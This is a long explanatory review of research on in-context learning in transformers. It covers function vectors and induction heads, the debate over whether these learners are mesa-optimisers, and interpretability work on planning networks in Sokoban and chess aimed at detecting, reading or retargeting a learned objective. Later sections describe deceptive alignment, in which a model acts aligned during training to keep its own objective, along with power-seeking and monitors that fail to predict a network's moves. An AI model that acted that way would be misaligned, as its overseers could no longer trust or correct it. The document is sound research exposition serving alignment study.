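Deutch, Magar and colleagues (2023), in *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited*, re-examined the main evidence that prompting resembles fine-tuning in a real language model. Dai and colleagues had recorded the output of each attention layer with no examples ($h_0$), with examples in the prompt ($h_{\text{prompt}}$) and after fine-tuning on them ($h_{\text{tuned}}$). They then compared the directions of the two changes:

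$$\cos\left(h_{\text{prompt}} - h_0,\; h_{\text{tuned}} - h_0\right)$$

A score of 1 means that prompting and fine-tuning change the output in the same direction, and 0 means that the two changes are unrelated. Dai and colleagues rescaled the outputs before subtracting them, and Deutch and colleagues showed that this can give two random changes a score of 0.25. They removed the rescaling and added a baseline, a network with random weights, which can't learn in context. On SST-2 the trained model scored 0.05 and the untrained one 0.09. The trained model scored higher on only one of the five datasets they compared.

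On a second measure, based on changes in attention weights, the trained model beat the untrained network on three of the five datasets, scoring 0.31 against 0.05 on SST-5, another set of reviews. The general statement by Deutch and colleagues that untrained models score at least as well is therefore too strong. They also point out that fine-tuning adjusts each layer using error signals from all the later ones, whereas in-context learning happens in a forward pass, where each layer runs before the later ones. A version of gradient descent in which each layer learns only from its own prediction raised the average score from 0.10 to 0.17 on the first measure and from 0.27 to 0.34 on the second, still far from 1.

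These results count against the idea that a prompt has the same effect as fine-tuning the model on the prompt's examples. They are much weaker evidence against von Oswald and colleagues' proposal that a transformer fits a small linear model inside its activations. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't search every part of LLaMA that might hold such an inner model. They also fine-tuned for 200 passes over the examples, while a 32-layer network has room for at most a few dozen steps of fitting.

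### Function vectors

Other researchers studied language models directly and looked for where a model represents the task in its prompt. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, used prompts such as "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model completes with "Yellow". They suspected that the earlier layers compress the examples into a single vector, which the later layers apply to the query.

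To separate these stages, they ran the model on the examples followed by an irrelevant query, "Plum →", and saved the activation at the last arrow after a middle layer. They then ran it on "Corn →" with no examples and replaced the arrow's activation at that layer with the saved one, which was now the model's only information about the task. Across 18 simple tasks and seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion weights, this procedure kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy of ordinary prompting. Without examples or a saved activation, accuracy was 10 to 20 per cent.

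Hendel and colleagues also inserted a vector for one task into a prompt that demonstrated another. In one case, the examples showed how to pick the last item in a list, but the vector came from prompts about picking the first. The model picked the first item 78 per cent of the time.

This is hard to explain with the simplest gradient account. The linear-attention construction never computes the fitted rule separately from the query, so a vector saved while the model was processing "Plum" would contain a prediction for "Plum" and would not help with "Corn". On these tasks, the models seem to form a representation of the task that works for any query. They might still use some other form of gradient descent to compute it.

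Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this representation to particular attention heads. For each task $t$, they averaged the output of every head over many prompts. They then shuffled the labels in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and replaced one head's output at a time with its average. A head scored highly if this raised the probability of the correct answer. The function vector is the sum of the average outputs $\bar a_h^{\,t}$ of the highest-scoring heads, a set written $\mathcal{A}$:

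$$v_t = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a_h^{\,t}$$

They used only ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights. To test the vector, they added it to the model's activations about a third of the way through the layers. The table gives the average accuracy on six tasks, including finding antonyms and translating English words into French.

| Model | Shuffled labels | Shuffled labels plus vector | No examples | No examples plus vector |
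|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6 billion weights) | 39.1% | 90.8% | 5.5% | 57.5% |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 32.5% | 90.7% | 6.7% | 57.1% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 52.3% | 96.5% | 8.2% | 83.8% |

These figures cover only queries the model could answer when given ten proper examples, so they measure how much of an existing ability the vector restores. The vector also works in prompts with a different format from those it came from. Given the start of a sentence about what a word means, GPT-J produced the word's antonym 1.5 per cent of the time without the antonym vector and 55.2 per cent with it. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which suggests that it triggers a computation in later layers rather than containing the answer.

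Function vectors work better in some models than in others. In *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026), the vector for capitalising words was 100 per cent accurate in a version of Google's Gemma-2 but 6 per cent accurate in Mistral, another open model.

Researchers also know little about how a model builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a weighted sum of contributions from each example. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) supports this by blocking attention between the examples, extracting a vector for each one, and fitting one set of weights, shared across many prompts, for combining them. Gibson and colleagues found a similar sum in their small transformer, whose task recognition head averages evidence over the whole sequence. But a gradient step is also a sum over examples, so these results don't show which algorithm a language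 model uses.

### Induction heads and function-vector heads

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the heads that carry function vectors with induction heads, which Olsson and colleagues had proposed as the main source of in-context learning. They studied 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored each head for induction, based on its attention in Olsson and colleagues' test with repeated random sequences, and for function vectors, based on Todd and colleagues' label-shuffling test. They classed the top 2 per cent of heads on the first score as induction heads and the top 2 per cent on the second as function-vector heads.

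In seven of the 12 models, no head was both an induction head and a function-vector head, and in the other five the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But in most models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90 to 95 per cent of all heads. Ablating induction heads can therefore also remove heads that help to carry function vectors.

Yin and Steinhardt's first ablations had this flaw. They replaced the outputs of 1 to 20 per cent of a model's heads with their averages and measured accuracy on 19 tasks, with ten examples per prompt. Removing induction heads did more damage than removing random heads. But when they repeated the experiment and spared the top function-vector heads, removing induction heads did about as little damage as removing random ones in models with more than a billion weights. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads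 still reduced accuracy substantially, and the difference between the two ablations grew with model size. In the smallest model, with 70 million weights, both kinds of head mattered about equally.

The few-shot comparison somewhat favors function-vector heads, because they are identified by how much they raise accuracy on few-shot tasks, while induction heads are identified by their attention to random tokens. Yin and Steinhardt reduced this advantage by using different tasks for scoring and testing. When they repeated Olsson and colleagues' comparison of the 500th and 50th tokens, removing induction heads did more harm than removing function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million weights. Much of the disagreement therefore comes from measuring two different abilities. Induction heads help a model use earlier text of any kind, while few-shot tasks depend mainly on function-vector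 heads.

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova reached a different conclusion with newer models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Removing a small number of induction heads lowered performance on abstract patterns by up to about 32 per cent, bringing it close to guessing. On language tasks, the models then did little better with examples than without them. Yin and Steinhardt attribute such results to heads that do both jobs. That may explain the results on language tasks, but they didn't test these two models. Abstract patterns may also depend more on matching and copying than language tasks do.

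The two kinds of head are also connected in training. In the Pythia models, a family with public snapshots from training, induction heads appeared after about 1,000 of 143,000 steps and function-vector heads after about 16,000. Many, though not all, function-vector heads began as induction heads, but the reverse was not observed. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps a model learn the more complex one. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) divides function-vector heads into writers and cancellers, which have opposing effects on the answer.

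### Recognising a task or learning it

A function vector for translation is useful only to a model that already knows both languages. This fits the rival account of in-context learning as recognition. In its simplest form, the model weighs up the tasks it knows from training:

$$p(y \mid x, S) = \sum_t p(y \mid x, t)\; p(t \mid S)$$

$S$ is the set of examples and $p(t \mid S)$ is the probability that they come from task $t$. The examples affect only this probability. The model learns how to carry out each task, $p(y \mid x, t)$, during training.

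Gibson and colleagues found that training can push a system towards recognising familiar tasks even when it is able to learn new ones. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a simple regression method trained on 16 linear tasks. At first, it based its predictions on the average task. Later, it came close to recovering whichever rule had produced the examples. With further training, its predictions moved towards the nearest of the 16 training tasks. With so few tasks, always choosing one of them gives the lowest training error.

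Researchers can separate recognition from learning by changing the labels. Suppose that a prompt sorts words into animals and foods, and the new word is "horse":

| Labels in the examples | Answer from recognition alone | Answer from learning the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Natural: animals are "animal", foods are "food" | animal | animal |
| Swapped: animals are "food", foods are "animal" | animal | food |
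| Invented: animals are "foo", foods are "bar" | a guess | foo |

*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) reports this experiment on models with 3 to 4 billion weights from three families, using 12 examples per prompt. It measures a model's preference for the label that fits the examples as a difference in log probability. One part of this preference, $R$, comes from the examples, and the other, $P$, comes from the labels' usual meanings. The total is $R + P$ with natural labels and $R - P$ with swapped labels, so measuring both totals gives both parts.

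$R$ was about 2.7 to 2.9 nats and $P$ about 2.2 to 2.7. At the midpoints of these ranges, a model favours the label that matches the examples by roughly 190 to 1 when the labels are natural, but by only 1.4 to 1 when they are swapped. A model that could only recognise the familiar labelling would have an $R$ of about zero, so these models do learn from the examples, although what they learned in training affects their answers nearly as much.

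Fine-tuning works better than prompting when labels are swapped. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) used a task in which a model decides whether a series of steps leads back to the starting point, with the answers "yes" and "no" swapped. Models did poorly with examples in the prompt and significantly better with fine-tuning. Here too, prompting has a different effect from gradient descent on the model's own weights.

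Several researchers have tried to find separate parts of the network for recognition and learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies one set of heads that attends to the example labels and helps the model recognise the possible answers, and another that attends more to the query and helps the model choose the correct one. Induction heads contribute mainly by making the possible labels available. This would help explain why random labels did so little harm in Min and colleagues' experiments.

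*Task Schema and Binding* (Kim, 2025) used activation patching on nine models with 370 million to 13 billion weights. Patching late feedforward blocks transferred the type of task from one prompt to another in every case. Transferring the pairings of inputs and outputs required patching the vector that each layer adds to, which succeeded 62 per cent of the time. These results support a division between task type and input-output pairings, though a less complete one than Kim's word "proving" suggests.

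Researchers disagree about how knowledge from training interferes with learning from context. Kim attributes the interference to attention going to the wrong examples, usually recent ones, and finds no direct competition between answers at the output. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, however, removing most of the feedforward blocks reduced the preference for the correct label by 3.8 nats with natural labels but only 1.1 with arbitrary symbols. This suggests that those blocks directly supply much of the labels' usual meaning.

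Even success with invented labels is limited evidence of learning. A model that labels animals "foo" and foods "bar" can already distinguish animals from foods and has to learn only which label goes with which category. Gemini 1.5's translation into Kalamang is better evidence that a commercial model can learn something new from context, but it doesn't show how the model does so.

### What carries over to deployed models

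The largest model in any of these tests was the Llama 2 model that Todd and colleagues used, which has less than half as many weights as GPT-3 had in 2020. Most recent work hasn't used larger models, and Kim's largest had 13 billion weights. Most of the models tested had also received little or no training after learning to predict text, whereas companies train their products further to follow instructions and solve problems.

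The proofs apply at any scale, since a large transformer can do what a small one can. Function vectors have the best experimental support. They appear in several model families and restored more of the missing accuracy in Llama 2 70B than in GPT-J, so it is reasonable to expect them in larger models on simple tasks. Hendel and colleagues warn that harder tasks, such as reasoning about arithmetic, may need more than one vector. Evidence about particular heads is less safe to extrapolate, because the importance of induction heads for few-shot tasks changed between models with 70 million weights and models with 7 billion.

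The balance between recognition and learning probably also changes with model size. Anwar and colleagues cite evidence that context overrides training more readily in larger models, so the near-tie in models with 3 to 4 billion weights may not hold for those in commercial use.

Shen and colleagues found that the difference between prompting and fine-tuning by gradient descent barely changed from 1.5 to 7 billion weights, which gives no reason to expect the two to converge in larger models. Language models may still fit a small inner model by gradient steps, but none of these tests found one. Researchers who want to control such an optimiser in a deployed system would first have to show that it exists and find its in-context objective. For now, the function vector is the part of in-context learning that researchers can most reliably locate and change.

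## Is an in-context learner an optimiser with a goal of its own?

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald and colleagues wrote that trained transformers "become mesa-optimizers", meaning that they learn models by gradient descent in their forward pass. The term came from a warning about trained systems that pursue the wrong objective, so the claim alarmed some alignment researchers, while others saw it as a play on words. Lawrence Chan, an alignment researcher, summarised the work in *Paper: Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* on the Alignment Forum, a website for such research, where commenters argued over what counts as an optimiser.

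A commenter called davidad called the result "strong empirical evidence that mesa-optimizers are real in practice". Chan agreed that the networks fitted Hubinger and colleagues' definition, which requires internal search and an "explicitly represented" objective, because they used gradient descent, an optimisation algorithm, to reduce squared error on the examples. Another commenter objected that the dangerous optimisers are those that weigh real-world consequences, and Chan answered that consequences aren't part of the definition. If they were, it would exclude the training process itself, which everyone calls optimisation.

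The commenter nostalgebraist made a different objection, to the words "explicitly represented". They argued that the loss was hardcoded, so nothing in the network represented an objective that anyone could swap for another.

### Squared error as a fixed rule

Suppose the context gives the values 2, 2 and 8, and a network has to predict the next value. The best guess depends on how it measures error:

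| Prediction | Total squared error | Total absolute error | Largest single error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 24 | 8 | 4 |
| 5 | 27 | 9 | 3 |

Minimising squared error gives 4 (the mean), minimising absolute error gives 2 (the median), and minimising the largest error gives 5. A network fixed on squared error always answers 4, while a retargetable one could give any of the three answers if someone changed only its objective.

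Gradient descent on squared error starts from an estimate $m$ and moves it by the sum of the errors times a learning rate, here 0.1:

$$m_{\text{new}} = m + 0.1\,[(2-m)+(2-m)+(8-m)] = 0.7\,m + 1.2$$

From 0, the estimate goes to 1.2, then 2.04, then about 2.63, and it approaches 4. A circuit that does this multiplies each estimate by 0.7 and adds 1.2. Both numbers come from the context, and no part of the circuit contains an instruction to square anything. *Convergence dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned objectives* (2025) points out that the gradient step for any quadratic loss is a multiplication plus an addition, whatever architecture carries it out.

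Absolute error requires a different computation because each value moves the estimate up or down by the same amount, however far away it is. Multiplication and addition of this kind cannot reproduce that.

nostalgebraist described this as the difference between a program that can differentiate any function it receives and a program that computes one function, which happens to be the derivative of another. The regression transformers are the second kind, so nostalgebraist considered it "vacuous" to call them optimisers, because every program optimises something if the observer can choose the objective afterwards. For instance, a program that always prints 7 minimises the distance between its output and 7.

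The comparison is a little unfair to von Oswald and colleagues. Their objective correctly predicted how much accuracy a trained layer would lose on unusually large inputs, which an objective invented afterwards could not have done. Squared error is a good description of what that layer computes. But Hubinger and colleagues' definition requires the objective to appear inside the computation, and a good description of a computation need not appear there. Nostalgebraist seems to be right on that narrower point.

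It is also doubtful that these networks search. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* reports that small transformers, trained with a penalty on the size of their weights, reached the least-squares answer mainly by a direct formula. They did the division in that formula with layer normalisation, a standard step that rescales each vector. Such a network could reach 4 without passing through 1.2 and 2.04. *No convincing evidence for gradient descent in activation*, another Alignment Forum post, objects that one gradient step on a linear model is itself a linear operation, so it is unsurprising that a linear layer can learn it. The post also questions the evidence from GD++, the variant that matched deeper networks, because its extra adjustable numbers make a match easier to obtain.

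Defenders of the label could point out that every prompt changes the objective, but it does so only by changing the data. Given 2, 2 and 2, the same network minimises a different sum and answers 2, but it still measures error in the same way. A language model may have to work out from its prompt what to aim for, and as nostalgebraist noted, a result about a fixed loss can't explain how it would do that.

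### How much of the circuit may change?

Chan accepted that "optimiser" could sensibly mean a retargetable search process, and added the objection to his post. He then asked how easy to retarget the process would have to be. Would it be enough if a circuit performed gradient descent on squared, absolute or largest error depending on the prompt? What if no prompt could switch it, but changing a parameter inside the network could? At some point, so much of the circuit has changed that it is a new circuit rather than the old one with a new target. Chan suspected that there was no clear cutoff, as with "agent" and most other terms in alignment.

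A small addition to the example supports him. Suppose the circuit caps each value's pull on the estimate at some limit $c$ before adding the pulls together. With $c$ at 4 or more, the estimate still settles at 4. With $c = 1$ it settles at 2.5, and with $c = 0.1$ at 2.05. Changing $c$ alone therefore moves the estimate from the mean almost to the median. Statisticians call the loss behind this the Huber loss. It is natural to call $c$ part of a represented objective, but it would be much less natural if the same change required new values for thousands of weights.

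Alex Flint treats retargetability as a matter of degree in *The ground of optimization*. He asks whether a microscopic change to a system would give it a different target. A robot that moves a vase is easy to retarget this way because its goal is stored in a few memory registers, while a ball rolling into a valley can't be. A tree is in between, since changing the shape of its leaves would mean editing the genes in all its cells.

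Flint, however, requires an optimising system to keep heading for its target when something disturbs it, but doesn't require it to be retargetable. One of his examples is a program that finds the square root of two by gradient descent, with the derivative written into the code. If someone overwrites its estimate halfway through, the next steps correct the error. He doesn't count a network that recognises faces in a single pass as an optimising system, because it has no such tendency.

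By this standard, a hardcoded loss doesn't disqualify the regression transformers, but they would have to recover from interference. In the example, if a researcher changed the estimate from 1.2 to 3, the next steps would move it to 3.3, then 3.51, and on towards 4. The experiment is harder in a real network. In von Oswald and colleagues' construction, the estimate exists only implicitly, in the errors stored with every example, so the researcher would have to alter all of them consistently, and early enough for the remaining layers to correct the estimate. It would be easier with Huang and colleagues' transformers, described in *Convergence dynamics*, which take several gradient steps by writing each new estimate into their own context, where the researcher could edit it.

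In *Transformers as Statisticians*, Bai, Chen and colleagues (2023) went some way towards the circuit that Chan imagined. They proved that a transformer with $L+1$ layers can approximate $L$ steps of gradient descent on many convex losses, not only squared error. The main condition is that the loss's derivative can be built from ReLUs, functions that are zero up to a threshold and then rise in a straight line. The cap in the example meets this condition. They also designed a transformer that checks whether the labels are all 0 or 1, for which one attention layer with six heads is enough. It then approximates logistic regression, which fits probabilities, if they are, or least squares if the labels vary continuously.

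The same weights can therefore reduce different losses in different contexts. But the transformer selects from options already built into it, based on the data, and a user can't give it a new objective. The evidence from training is weaker than the proofs. Bai and colleagues trained one transformer on regression data with two noise levels, which call for different penalties on large weights, and it came close to the lowest possible error on both. Switching objectives would produce this result, but low error doesn't show how the network achieved it.

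Function vectors, which researchers have found in language models, look more like a switch. Inserting one made a model pick the first item in a list when its examples called for the last. This redirected the model's behaviour, but it doesn't show that later layers search for outputs that score well on the inserted task. They may just carry out a procedure that the vector selects.

### What deception and power-seeking require

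The participants were arguing about three properties that a system can have separately: reducing a loss on its context, representing an objective that someone could change, and choosing actions for their effects on the world. Flint's square-root program has only the first. A chess program with checkmate written into its code chooses moves for their effects on the game, but nobody could change its aim without rewriting the code.

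Researchers still use "mesa-optimisation" to mean different things. *Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressive Transformers* (Zheng, 2024) defines the mesa-optimisation hypothesis as the claim that a trained transformer's forward pass is equivalent to optimising some inner objective on its context, which here means only reducing a loss. *Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of AI systems, describes mesa-optimisation as learned models pursuing objectives that diverge from their training goals. Anyone who applies this second meaning to the regression results will wrongly think that researchers have already found the failure Hubinger and colleagues feared.

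Power-seeking depends on the effects of actions. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) use the example of the video game Pac-Man, in which a player can walk into a ghost and die or go the other way and reach a cherry or an apple. If these three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order, death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and survival is best in the other four. Most goals favour staying alive because survival keeps more outcomes available. Turner and Tadepalli prove that the same tendency holds for any retargetable way of making decisions, even one that is far from optimal.

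Unlike nostalgebraist, Turner and Tadepalli apply retargetability to the training process, meaning that developers who swap the rewards get a system that behaves differently. The trained system can seek power even if it has a single aim that nobody can change. A network that fails nostalgebraist's test is a weaker example of an optimiser, but it may still be unsafe.

Their theorem counts every reordering of the rewards equally, although developers choose rewards with care. Even a player who picks outcomes at random meets the definition, so the tendency isn't evidence of planning. The theorem also doesn't apply to a regression network whose possible answers are 2, 4 and 5, because none of these numbers leaves more options open than the others. Changing the loss only changes which number the network gives.

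Deception requires still more. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes a model that pursues an objective of its own, knows it is in training, and acts aligned to keep training from changing that objective. Such a model chooses its outputs for their effect on its future weights. The regression transformers have no reason to do this. Von Oswald and colleagues explain that the linear model they fit exists only in the network's short-term memory, and the network builds a new one for each sequence. The rule for building it persists in the weights, but the squared error on 2, 2 and 8 is the same whether or not those weights survive the next training update, so preserving them would not reduce it.

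### Whose objective is it?

Inner misalignment can occur without deception. *Deep Learning for Physicists* notes that a learned objective and the training loss have to agree only on the training data. In the regression experiments, von Oswald and colleagues trained their networks to minimise squared error on the next observation. For the linear systems they used, the least-squares fit to the past is also the maximum-likelihood estimate of the rule, the one that makes the observations most probable. The two objectives therefore agreed, because reducing squared error on the context was a good way to reduce the training loss. Von Oswald and colleagues called this process a mesa-optimiser to stress that training had produced it, and didn't claim that its objective conflicted with the training loss.

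Other experiments left the network even less room for an aim of its own. *In-context learning of solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) gave the network 50 noisy examples in each training problem and defined the correct answer as the least-squares prediction, not the value that the underlying rule had produced. The experimenters chose the objective and graded the network on how well it reproduced that prediction.

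Even so, these results remove one reason for doubting that learned optimisers will appear, which is the belief that gradient descent would never find something as elaborate as an optimisation algorithm. *Institutional AI* lists the pressure to compress as a cause of mesa-optimisation, since one algorithm takes less space than a table of answers. Von Oswald and colleagues' dynamical systems are a clear example of this pressure because every sequence follows a new rule, and training on them produced something close to a general method of fitting. A sceptic can still reply that fitting a line is very different from weighing consequences, and that training may favour the first without favouring the second.

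The match with least squares is also weakest on unfamiliar inputs, which are the main worry in inner alignment. If a transformer minimised squared error, a context designed to mislead a least-squares program should mislead the transformer equally. *Understanding In-Context Learning of Linear Models in Transformers Through an Adversarial Lens* (2024) tested this by altering the example inputs to force a chosen wrong prediction. Contexts designed against least squares had similar effects on some kinds of transformer but not on others. Contexts designed against transformers produced much larger disagreements between the transformers and least squares, and these grew as the chosen prediction moved further from the training data. "It minimises squared error" is therefore a poor guide to what these transformers will do on unfamiliar inputs.

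A stricter test would leave the objective ambiguous during training. The values 2, 4 and 6 have the same mean, median and midpoint, so a network trained only on evenly spaced values could learn to minimise any of the three corresponding kinds of error. Testing it on 2, 2 and 8 would reveal which one it had learned, much as blue doors and red furniture would reveal what the maze agent had learned to seek. Even a surprising answer would show only a flaw in how the network predicts. To find out whether training produces optimisers that choose actions for their consequences, researchers have to study networks that act, such as ones that plan moves in a game.

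## How could knowing the algorithm help people control a learned optimiser?

Understanding a learned optimiser's algorithm could help developers control it in four ways. They could detect which models contain such an optimiser and test those more closely. They could read its objective and compare it with the intended one. They could change the objective inside the trained model. Or they could replace the hidden process with a layer whose objective engineers wrote themselves.

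| Route to control | What people need to know | Nearest demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the optimiser | Which internal computations amount to optimisation | Networks that plan moves in chess and in Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle |
| Read its objective | Where the network scores its options, and what the score measures | An account of how a Sokoban network chooses between routes |
| Change its objective | How the rest of the network uses that score | A maze network that researchers redirected to other squares |
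| Replace it with an explicit layer | What the layer's inputs represent | A layer that solves a least-squares problem exactly |

For the first three routes, the best evidence comes from networks that learned to play games.

### Detecting a planner

In Sokoban, a player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a network that learned the game from rewards, with no built-in search procedure or model of the rules. The network isn't a transformer. Its activations form a grid that matches the board square by square, and it runs three layers over that grid three times before each move.

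Bush and colleagues counted the network as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by their predicted consequences and acted on them. To look for plans, they trained linear probes on the activations at a single square to predict whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. Other probes predicted the agent's own steps. Both kinds did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the predictions traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The network built these routes forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and abandoned some that turned out to be blocked. The routes became more accurate when the team made the agent stand still for five steps.

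Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, tested a similar network on harder levels. Their probe could predict over 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps in advance. The agent sometimes walks in a circle before touching any box, although every step reduces its reward. The plan improved faster during these circles than at other times, and forcing the agent to wait for six steps at the start eliminated about three quarters of the early circles. The agent was apparently circling to gain time to plan, which someone who watched only its moves could easily have taken for a mistake.

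Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then worked out much of the algorithm from the weights. The network's state has 96 grids, called channels, 59 of which hold the plan. For instance, one channel is active on squares from which a box will move right. Small sets of weights extend each route one square at a time. Walls produce negative activations that spread back along a route and cancel it, and when two routes compete for a box, the more active one suppresses the other. To test this account, the team erased what some channels had stored from the previous step. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels reduced the share of levels solved by 41 per cent, compared with 10.5 per cent for erasing the 37 channels that don't hold the plan.

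The 2025 paper concludes that agentic mesa-optimisers exist. It contrasts this network with transformers that do regression in context, which it doesn't classify as agentic. The group's earlier paper concluded, with low confidence, that the same network did not search by comparing the values of several plans, because a probe for those values had failed. The probes alone could not show whether the network was searching, and the group changed its assessment after tracing the weights. Tracing them was feasible because the network has only 1.29 million weights and a layout that matches the board.

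*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied a larger network, a transformer with 109 million weights that treats each square of the board as a token. The network comes from Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that normally combines it with a separate search program. The paper tested the network without that program, on about 22,500 puzzles that it solved and a weaker version did not, since these were likely to require looking ahead.

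The team replaced the network's activations, one square at a time, with activations from slightly altered positions. The square where the player's second move would land was unusually important for choosing the first move. Replacing that square's activations in the tenth layer typically had an effect equivalent to lowering the probability of the correct first move from 50 to 13 per cent. One attention head often carried information from that square back to the square of the first move. Removing the single attention weight linking the two squares, out of about 1.5 million weights, had a similarly large effect in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe could also predict the player's second move with 92 per cent accuracy. Cruz (2025) found in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more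 than one line of play.

In both games, the researchers knew what a plan would look like and where to look for it. A language model has no board, and a plan to mislead its developer could take many forms, so failing to find a planner would be weak evidence that the model doesn't contain one.

Finding a planner also doesn't reveal what the network will do. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move that Leela would choose if its computation stopped at each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which an intermediate layer chose the winning move but the final output was a different move. Look-ahead still worked in these positions, but the later layers increasingly favoured safe moves, and most of the winning moves involved a sacrifice. When the team steered the network away from safe play, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles. A monitor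 that read only the look-ahead would have mispredicted the network's original move in all 8,648 puzzles.

### Changing the plan

Bush and colleagues next tried to change the Sokoban network's plans. They built levels with a long route and a short one, which the network would normally take. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long route. An attempt counted as successful only if the network solved the level by the long route.

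| Plan that the team changed | Success with the probe's vectors | Success with random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own route | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| The route of a box | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. These interventions show that the network uses the plans the probes detect. They don't show that anyone can change its goal, because every successful intervention still ended with the boxes on their targets.

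On standard difficult levels, Taufeeque and colleagues succeeded in 49 per cent of their attempts to change a box's direction to one they had chosen. The figure rose to 82 per cent when they tried all three alternative directions and counted success in any of them. When they stopped intervening, the network usually found a better plan and followed it. This looks like the tendency to recover from interference that Flint requires of an optimising system. But they had edited only one square at a time, and they suggest that the network may have returned to its old plan because the other squares still contained it. In either case, people would have to keep correcting the plan. If they could change the objective instead, the network would itself plan towards the new one.

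Jenner and colleagues' interventions did less, since they only lowered the probability of the best move. Sandmann and colleagues changed the network's balance between safe and aggressive play, but the objective was still to find the winning move.

Knowing the full algorithm helped less with this kind of control than one might expect. On the looser measure, editing the box channels directly succeeded 86 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the probe, at 82 per cent. Direct editing made a larger difference to the agent's own movements, raising success from 21 to 53 per cent. The most striking use of the algorithm was to make the network more capable. Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, which let the network hold longer plans. Although it had trained only on 10-by-10 grids, the network then solved a level on a 40-by-40 grid, with a small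 probe replacing the output layer, which accepts only boards of the original size.

### Reading the objective

The Sokoban network's reward is 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box placed on a target, minus 0.1 for every step. A perfect copy of this objective would score a long route lower than a short one. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* proposes that the network's channel activations work as a rough score for routes, but finds no sign that they include the step penalty. The network tends to choose short routes because routes grow by a few squares per pass, so a short one usually connects a box to its target first and then suppresses the alternatives.

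The team used this difference to make the agent take the longer of two paths. This is the clearest case in these experiments of researchers reading something like an objective, finding that it differs from the reward, and using the difference to change the network's behaviour. The mismatch was harmless, and the score is only partly like an explicit objective. Nobody could simply look up the network's preferences, because its preference for targets lies in the weights that start routes there and its preference for speed lies in the algorithm's timing.

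A commenter on *Trying to isolate objectives*, an Alignment Forum post, thought it very likely that most toy models trained with rewards would lack an explicit representation of an objective. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent* (2025) supports this for one agent with 5 million weights. Probes for its current goal did no better than probes given only the agent's observations. The agent seemed to have learned reflexes suited to each goal rather than long-term goal-directed reasoning that someone could redirect.

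### "Retarget the search"

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, proposed a direct way to change an objective in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022). He argued that if interpretability tools were good enough, people could use them to align a system directly, instead of adding them to a complicated training scheme. The proposal has three steps:

1. Find the system's internal concept for the thing people want it to pursue, such as what the user intends.
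2. Find its internal search process.
3. Connect the two, so that the search pursues that concept.

If knowing the algorithm let people set the optimiser's objective themselves, training would no longer determine it, which would solve inner alignment. Outer alignment would remain a problem, since people would still have to choose a good objective.

Wentworth assumes that the system has a usable concept of the target. This relies on a version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts because those concepts summarise the world well. He also assumes that Hubinger and colleagues were right about learned optimisers, and that training produces a general-purpose search process that can work towards many different objectives. He accepts that either assumption could fail, but argues that if the first did, many rival schemes would fail too,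 and that a system without such a search process might be much less dangerous.

He also expects the work to be messier than a three-step process. People would probably have to express the target in the system's internal concepts instead of finding it ready-made. They might also have to redirect the search repeatedly during training, before a misaligned system could develop. He wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, because a slightly wrong target could be disastrous.

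*The pointer resolution problem*, a later post, questions the first assumption. A model may have concepts that correspond to what people care about, but they could be very fuzzy. A search that optimises hard for a fuzzy concept could settle on a case that fits the model's concept but not what people meant.

Most of the replies to *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* were about the search. One commenter expected advanced systems to rely mainly on heuristics (rules of thumb), which need less computation. A system might pick the best of ten plans, but most of its intelligence would lie in how it came up with them. If all ten were ways to win a chess game and someone changed the final choice to favour keeping pawns, the system would pick the winning plan that kept the most pawns, which may be far from the best way to keep pawns.

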